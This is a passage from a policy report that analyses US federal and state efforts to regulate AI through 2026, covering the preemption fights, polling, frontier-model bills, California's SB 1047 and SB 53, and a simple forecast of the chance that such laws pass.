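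That margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Cruz had been arguing for the ban hours earlier, and once the deal collapsed, other supporters had no reason to vote on the losing side. The House had already passed the ban. The vote shows that one attempt failed, but it doesn't prove that 99 senators would oppose every version of preemption.

### What polls found about preemption

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) covers a May 2025 survey of 1,022 voters by the polling firm Echelon Insights. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, covers a June survey about the ban that the institute and YouGov conducted with 763 voters. In November the institute asked about adding preemption to the defense bill. Common Sense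 Media and the institute both campaigned against preemption.

| Poll | Proposal | Opposed | In favor | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban, in the budget bill | 59% | – | – |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year ban | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state AI rules, in the defense bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |

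None of these majorities reaches the usual cut-off of about 70 percent, although roughly 75 percent of those with an opinion were opposed in both of the institute's polls. The plainly worded questions probably give the best estimate. In the Common Sense Media survey, 81 percent agreed that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", while 59 percent opposed the ban itself.

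Opposition crossed party lines but was weaker among Republicans. In November, 43 percent of Trump voters opposed preemption, 25 percent supported it and 32 percent were unsure, while Harris voters opposed it by 70 to 14 percent. Figures for smaller groups are less reliable. Voters under 35 opposed the ban by more than seven to one in June but opposed the defense bill version by less than three to one five months later. The questions differed slightly, but the small sample more likely explains most of that change.

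### Why status quo bias favored the majority

Preemption required a new federal law, so the usual obstacles in Congress protected the public's position. Supporters needed the House, the Senate and the president to agree on one text, so opponents could block it at any one of the three.

In the Gilens data, 75 percent of the changes that most middle-income people opposed failed, while only about 30 percent of those that a narrow majority favored passed. A majority of 57 percent is therefore much more likely to get its way if it wants Congress to do nothing. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI would have expected the ban to fail, so its defeat is weak evidence that Congress will enact the AI rules that larger majorities favor.

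Congress could still preempt state AI laws. A quarter of the unpopular changes in the Gilens data became policy within four years, a window that runs to mid-2029 for the June 2025 poll. The president's support makes preemption more likely, since the administration's position mattered more than any lobby's in the policy fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the defense bill. On December 2 he conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but said Republican leaders were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text left out preemption despite President Trump's support, MeriTalk reported.

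### The executive order and what followed

On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to curb state AI laws without a vote in Congress. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud.

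The order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in an op-ed four days after the signing. The administration has to either persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or make the law expensive for the state to keep.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. By late November, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws.

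Sources differ on how far the administration went in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote its act in May before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the Justice Department had filed in another case, supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. That ban targets the same kind of abuse as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had championed a year earlier.

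The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* describes a one-sentence memo in which the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that a state AI safety bill was "unfixable." The bill would have required frontier developers to publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public. The institute considers the memo a breach of the promise to leave child safety laws alone.

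Such pressure can influence a legislature even if the administration never wins a case. It did not stop state legislators in general, who introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

### How much preemption Congress now proposes

The proposals in Congress have steadily narrowed since 2025.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Nearly all state AI regulation, for ten years |
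| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | State AI regulation with exemptions, for five years |
| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | State AI laws, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New duties on AI developers in three areas |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The June draft by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that leading members of both parties criticized it harshly. The July bill limited preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and left states free to regulate the businesses that use AI and to protect minors. Trahan's November version adopts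 "floor preemption," under which the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law is stricter if, for example, it required faster incident reports but less thorough audits.

### Three bills on frontier AI

The revised FRONTIER Act is one of three bills on frontier developers that were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

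| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Chamber | House | Senate | House |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval for each release | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
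| Stage | New text for a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

Only the original FRONTIER Act has an earlier history in Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Its requirements for developers increase with their size and include published risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. One of the 11 AI bills that cleared committees that summer had the same main provisions. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, although she says they are still talking.

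The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models harm other people through actions nobody intended. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They think the draft's biggest problem is delay, because most measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

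Of these bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to the required government review that a majority of likely voters preferred to voluntary review in the AI Policy Institute's survey. The FRONTIER Act provides the independent testing that 72 percent wanted in the Gallup survey, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Pollsters have asked much less about liability for a model's unintended actions or limits on the growth of its abilities.

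More than a dozen groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws in a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. This is a broader alliance than most of the coalitions that defeated business in the lobbying fights of 1999 to 2002. The bills of late 2026 preserve stronger state laws, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not.

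The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which leaves very little time for all three bills. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act did too, but they had already won a unanimous Senate vote, which none of these three bills has.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Next Web reported that the draft would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and would have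 overridden some state laws. It also reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough."

The episode complicates Leicht's advice that lawmakers and companies negotiate technical rules away from public attention. Anthropic's draft was an attempt to do this. Safety advocates attacked it within days of the leak, and by early December the main bills had all moved in the opposite direction from the draft on state laws.

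On September 29, 2026, companies also made voluntary commitments to the president by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

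The accord could reduce the pressure for a law. Members of Congress who are reluctant to regulate can point to the auditors and say the problem is being handled. Shipan and Volden found that local smoking laws sometimes reduced the pressure on state legislatures in this way, though a voluntary promise is weaker than a local law and may satisfy fewer people. The September letter, sent two weeks before the accord, had already dismissed earlier voluntary agreements because they went only as far as companies allowed.

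It could also make a law easier to pass. Companies that already pay outside auditors have less to lose from a rule requiring them, and they gain if their competitors must pay too. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Sexual deepfakes offer a small precedent. In September 2024 Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would try to keep their models from producing such images, and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act seven months later. The law covers people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, not AI developers, so the promises did not lead directly to the law, but they didn't prevent it either.

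The accord's effect will probably depend on whether people can see when it fails. If an auditor reports a serious lapse that the company ignores, supporters of a law will have a concrete example to cite. Without published audit results, voters and members of Congress will find it hard to tell whether the promises are working.

### Campaign money and the November election

Both sides of the dispute have set up political funds. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, supports candidates who want a single, less restrictive national standard instead of state laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. It was founded by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Anthropic gave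 it $20 million in February 2026. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter.

The industry fund's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier developers and then lost his race for Congress in 2026. We can't tell from one defeat whether the money caused it. In the lobbying fights of 1999 to 2002, the side that gave more in campaign contributions did no better than chance. Technology companies lobbied heavily for preemption but did not get it in 2025. Money may still affect which candidates are willing to sponsor a bill, and a count of wins and losses on bills would miss that. Transformer expects campaign spending on AI in 2028 to far exceed spending in 2026.

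One experiment tested whether voters would punish a candidate for supporting preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, most of them in six states. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI and said whether it made them more or less likely to support that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support when they favored making AI companies liable for harm to children. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among Republican voters, but not in other states.

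Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence than an ordinary poll, but the experiment probably overstates the penalty. In a real campaign, voters have many other reasons to choose a candidate, and few voters will know the candidate's position on preemption. The researchers also grouped the states by Trump's vote only after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance. The same survey found that 62 percent of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI.

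Democrats won control of the House in November, so from January 2027 they will choose its committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. A Democrat will replace Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Hashim and colleagues write of Democrats retaking both chambers. In that case, Cruz, the leading sponsor of both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the ban on state laws, would also lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

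The new majority makes a House vote on one of the frontier bills much more likely and a new ban on state AI laws less likely. Any bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature. The president wants a light national standard that replaces state laws, while the leading Democratic bills set a minimum that states can exceed. The same disagreement has blocked a national privacy law since 2022.

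## What states have done about AI

By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed a safety law for frontier developers, while the three federal bills had yet to reach a vote. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The popular idea of regulating AI safety did become law in these states, but in a weaker form than SB 1047 proposed.

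### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in computing to train. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It also required them to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage, and banned release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to get yearly outside audits from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

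The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

At least seven polls covered SB 1047 in 2024. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey paid for by Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, found 78 percent in favor. The survey described the testing requirement and the dangers but included no argument against the bill. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) also cites a David Binder Research poll that found 77 percent of California voters in favor.

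Other polls found smaller majorities. The AI Policy Institute answered criticism of its earlier surveys by writing new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill after reading arguments for and against it. The table also includes the AI Policy Institute's July and August polls and a university poll that USC Today reported. The July poll is from the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

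| Poll, 2024 | Respondents | In favor | Opposed | In favor among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | California voters | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, August | California voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| University of Southern California | California voters | 56.9% | 14.7% | 79% |
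| YouGov, September | US registered voters | 78% | 12% | 87% |

None of the four California polls in the table reaches the usual cut-off of about 70 percent unless undecided voters are excluded. Support also seemed to weaken as respondents learned more. In the survey written with Ball, 54 percent sided with the bill's supporters after reading more detailed arguments, and 48 percent did after learning which public figures were on each side. When YouGov's second question offered only two choices, signing the bill or rejecting it, support rose from 78 to 80 percent and opposition from 12 to 20 percent, so most of the undecided seem to have chosen rejection.

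A ballot campaign against the bill would probably have used an argument like the one in a question from the *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), which told likely voters that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following orders from "state bureaucrats." Wiener answered that the cost thresholds exempted most startups. Opponents of Nevada's gun measure had also attacked it over cases it exempted.

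### Opponents, amendments and the veto

OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had lobbyists working on SB 1047 (Ghaffary, 2024). LAist reported that Meta and Google wrote to legislators against it, as did more than 130 startup founders, who warned that its vague language could "kill California tech." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and urged a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The bill's unusual allies included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large service workers' union.

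Wiener weakened the bill two weeks before it passed. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin lists the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and moved its main tasks to an existing one. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. A few changes strengthened the bill, such as a new duty to publish safety protocols and audit reports. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the cuts, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In the AI Policy Institute's August poll, voters had rejected the changes Anthropic wanted.

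In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

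Democrats held California's governorship and large majorities in both chambers, yet they failed to enact SB 1047, their own popular bill. Few voters would have held the veto against Governor Newsom, since hardly anyone named AI as a leading problem in 2024.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

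The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. It lists what Wiener had removed or reduced to answer opponents:

- a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- the maximum fine, which fell from $10 million to $1 million
- coverage by revenue, which now starts at $500 million a year instead of $100 million
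- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, which now go to a state office in confidence

Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The Senate passed an early version, which dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, by 37 to 0. It approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The best survey of Californians' opinions that year, by Carnegie California (2025), found that Republicans and Democrats agreed on much about AI, but its published findings are about AI in general,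 not this bill.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply with a weak plan as long as it follows it.

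The law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, though it exempts smaller companies from the main duties. Its only concession to his argument is that a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year. He seems to have changed his mind because the duties were lighter and the industry opposed the bill less, although the expert report also gave him a reason to sign that he had lacked in 2024.

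### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final law dropped the ban and is much closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

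| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the training computing cost | $1 million | $1 million |

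The gap between the fines is larger than the table shows. Under SB 1047, a first penalty for a model at the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum in the two bills that became law. But SB 53's fines apply to more kinds of violation, since a company can be fined for failing to publish its plan even if nobody is hurt.

Illinois adopted one of the duties California had cut. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

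None of the three laws fully establishes the mandatory testing before release that a majority of likely voters supported nationally. California and New York instead require companies to publish their own plans, which will usually include tests. As with food labels, whether the 2024 proposal counts as adopted in California depends on how strict the coder is.

### Colorado's law after passage

Counting a law when the governor signs it can also overstate what the public received. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess their effects and notify the people concerned.

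Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the AI act but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Businesses pressed for changes, and in an August 2025 special session legislators postponed the start to the end of June 2026. They rewrote the act in May 2026, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing to block it, so the duties approved in 2024 never applied to any company. The act would still be listed as a 2024 success in a data set of enacted AI laws.

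The long wait gave opponents a second chance to weaken the act after public attention had moved on. New York also left a year between signing its law and putting it into effect, and Illinois left almost 18 months before its audits start. Until then, opponents of the audits can try to persuade the legislature to delay or remove them, though a company that has already begun paying auditors for other reasons may not try.

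### Which state AI bills pass

Frontier safety bills are a tiny share of the AI bills in state legislatures. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) counted 386 AI bills across all 50 states in 2025, through October 20, and sorted them into three themes.

Bills on responsible governance, which mostly set up institutions or rules for the government's own operations, had the highest pass rate. Of 114 such bills, 44 had passed (38.6 percent), 64 were still active, and six had failed. The pass rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and it was lowest for bills that protect individuals.

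These rates imply that between 17 and 22 percent of the 386 bills had passed. Governance bills account for 44 laws, and the other 272 bills added at most 42, since neither remaining theme had a passage rate above 15.5 percent. The final figure for the 2025 bills could be higher, because many states let bills carry over to a second year and 80 percent of the transparency bills were still active. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat the count when the 2026 sessions end.

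The rate was similar between 2018 and 2022, when 27 of 181 state AI bills, or 15 percent, became law, according to Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. The two counts use different definitions of an AI bill, so they can't show whether the rate has risen. Both rates are far above the 1 to 2 percent for AI bills in Congress.

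State legislatures, like Congress with its defense bills, have found it easiest to regulate the government itself. Pollsters mostly ask about the other two themes, which put duties on companies. When a poll asks about company testing, a starting estimate near 15 percent for a single state bill is therefore better than the 39 percent for governance. The chance that at least one of several states acts is much higher.

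Bills on popular subjects did not always pass quickly. In the researchers' first count, the largest group of bills concerned intimate images published without consent and sexual images of children. None had yet become law, although Denford and colleagues expected near unanimity on the subject. The delay was probably because nearly every state already had a law on intimate images, which the new bills would only have extended.

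### States and parties

Denford and colleagues also looked for the kinds of state in which bills stall by comparing combinations of six conditions, including income, business climate, education and party control. Bills tended not to pass in states with few technology businesses or few highly educated workers, which the researchers attribute to a lack of expert help with drafting. Bills also stalled in rich states that lean Democratic, perhaps because those states host powerful technology companies. SB 1047 would fit that explanation. But six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, more than there are states, so some of these patterns could easily be due to chance.

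In statistical models by Parinandi and colleagues, states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, though the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance. States were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that legislators feared seeming to promote a technology that destroys jobs.

If the economic result holds, it complicates Leicht's argument that economic worry will increase the pressure for AI rules. The evidence covers only a few years, though. Inflation was a single national figure for each year, so comparing inflation levels is nearly the same as comparing years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short.

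Party mattered more in individual votes. Republicans had an estimated 84 percent chance of voting for bills to protect consumers from misuse of AI, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. The parties did not clearly differ on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development. Even the Republican figure is high, because the sample includes only bills that reached a final vote, and leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose. By 2022 the parties were also further apart on AI votes than on the average vote.

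For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2 percent. No one from California or Texas took part, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

Among the legislators who did, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant party difference. The parties differed over the method, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only 45 percent of all the legislators said they would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Public support for testing is much higher, so legislators may agree with voters that AI needs rules and still vote against the rule voters prefer.

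The researchers also studied the debates over four enacted laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Idaho's 2019 bill on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss court originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After legislators argued over racial bias, the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a duty to open the software's records to the public, and the bill passed without opposition. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race. A Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

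Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement on mild rules can hide disagreement that appears when someone proposes stronger rules. They also found that established industries sometimes help a bill pass. Idaho's bail companies, for example, backed the law on risk assessment software because the software threatened their business.

But party conflict can't explain why the frontier bills became weaker, because Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado while these laws were taking shape. In California and New York, the cuts addressed objections from companies and Democratic governors. In a Republican state, a similar bill would also have to overcome the preference for looser oversight, and probably pressure from the White House, as in Utah.

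### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, one part of the AI industry, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most of the measures would restrict data center construction in some way. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results are weak evidence about support for AI safety rules. Opponents of data centers mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Someone who uses AI every day and opposes new regulation of it could still vote against a data center that might raise electricity prices. The measures also came from places where residents had already organized against a project, so they are not a representative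 sample of American towns.

Status quo bias also helped these measures, unlike the ones on gun background checks, because voters with doubts about a data center could keep their town as it was by voting to restrict construction. The 41 results are not independent either, since all the votes were held on the same day, during the same national argument about AI.

Local governments control land use but have little power over how companies train and test models. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A town can therefore block a data center much more easily than it can require an AI company to undergo an audit.

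The two issues may still be connected, since support for a data center ban in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll was much lower when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. Some of the voters who opposed data centers in November may have wanted more control over the AI industry as a whole. Legislators who conclude this can respond most directly by limiting construction or electricity prices, but those limits would not make companies test their models.

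## Turning the record into a forecast for AI rules

Clear majorities supported proposals on guns, drug prices, food labels, privacy and AI, but the outcomes were very different. The salience ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Proposal | Support | Salience | Organized opposition | Who decided | Result | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on all gun sales, national | 80–90% | High | Gun groups with committed voters | Congress, with 60 Senate votes needed | Failed | 13 so far, since the 2013 vote |
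| Background checks, Nevada | 66–86% | High | Gun groups | Voters, after a veto | Passed with 50.4% | 7, from the first bill to the first checks |
| Medicare drug price negotiation | 80–90% | Moderate | Drug companies | Congress, by simple majority | Passed, but narrower | 19, from the ban to its repeal |
| Labels on genetically modified food | 82–93% | Low | Food and seed companies | Congress, after Vermont acted | Passed, with many exemptions | 3, from the 2013 poll |
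| National data privacy law | 72% | Low | Businesses and defenders of state laws | Congress | Failed | 8 so far, since California's law |
| Removal of fake intimate images | 77% | Moderate | Civil liberties groups, but no large company | Congress | Passed | Under 1, from the 2024 poll |
| AI safety law, California | 57–65% | Low | Technology companies | Legislature and governor | Vetoed, then passed in a weaker form | 1, from the veto |

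Five of the seven proposals in the table became law in some form, but that isn't an adoption rate because the table includes only prominent ones. The size of the majority also doesn't distinguish those that passed from those that failed. Background checks had about as much support as drug price negotiation, and California's AI bill had the least support.

In all five successes, supporters got around their opponents' best means of blocking the measure, made concessions, or had no large company against them. Democrats put drug price negotiation into a budget bill that couldn't be filibustered. Vermont's deadline left the food companies needing to overcome a filibuster. Supporters in Nevada bypassed the governor by going to the voters. No large company fought the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Senator Wiener dropped much of what technology companies had disliked about SB 1047 when he wrote SB 53. Three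 of the five laws did much less than the proposals in the polls.

Otherwise the winners have little in common. Food labels passed with little public attention, while Nevada voted on background checks during a national argument about guns. The winners took anywhere from less than a year to 19 years.

The federal AI bills of late 2026 most resemble the privacy bills, because both raise the same dispute over state laws.

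### From four years to one Congress

A forecast can start from the 43 percent of proposals with about 80 percent support that became federal policy within four years. A Congress lasts two years, so the figure needs converting. If a proposal has the same chance of passing each year, its chance of passing within *t* years is

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p(4))^(t/4)

Here p(4) is 0.43, so the chance that the proposal has not passed after four years is 0.57. The fourth root of 0.57 is 0.87, the chance that it has not passed after one year, and the square root is 0.75, the chance after two. The chance of passage is therefore about 13 percent in one year and 25 percent in two. These figures and the forecasts below are this report's own rough estimates, not figures published in the studies.

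The yearly chance of adoption is higher early on. Most adoptions in the Gilens data came within two years of the poll, and 30 of the 40 policy changes in the lobbying fights of 1999 to 2002 also came within two years. If three quarters of the popular proposals that passed did so in the first two years, the two-year chance of passing would be 32 percent, so 25 percent is a minimum for a newly popular proposal.

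Polls have found majorities for most AI rules since 2023, so these rules are no longer newly popular. With the same three-quarters split, about 68 of 100 popular proposals have not passed after two years, and 11 of those 68 pass in the next two, a 16 percent chance. The new Congress and the rise in attention to AI since August 2026 may move the odds part of the way back toward those of a newly popular proposal, so 25 percent is a reasonable middle value.

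A forecaster who agrees with Barabas that public support makes little difference would start from the 33 percent rate for all polled proposals and get a two-year chance of 18 percent.

### How organized groups change the odds

We can apply Gilens and Page's estimates for organized groups to a popular proposal by converting them into odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.

| Organized groups | Chance of adoption | Odds | Odds relative to neutral |
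|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 16% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 30% | 0.43 | 1 |
| Strongly in favor | 47% | 0.89 | 2.07 |

A 43 percent chance equals odds of 0.75. Strong opposition multiplies those odds by 0.44, to 0.34, which is a 25 percent chance. Strong support multiplies them by 2.07, to 1.56, which is a 61 percent chance. The time formula then gives the chances for shorter periods.

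| Organized groups | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| Neutral | 13% | 25% | 43% |
| Strongly in favor | 21% | 38% | 61% |

This calculation assumes that lobbies change the odds by the same factor at 80 percent public support as at 50 percent. It also treats 43 percent as the rate when lobbies are neutral, but the true neutral rate is probably a little higher because lobbies opposed change more often than they supported it. Finally, it assumes that lobbies caused the difference. If they tend to back proposals that were going to pass anyway, the adjustment is too large.

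The factors come from the same model that Bashir (2015) challenged over its result on average citizens. The estimate for organized groups is more reliable, but it covers 43 lobbies between 1981 and 2002, none of them an AI company.

### Three laws in the next Congress

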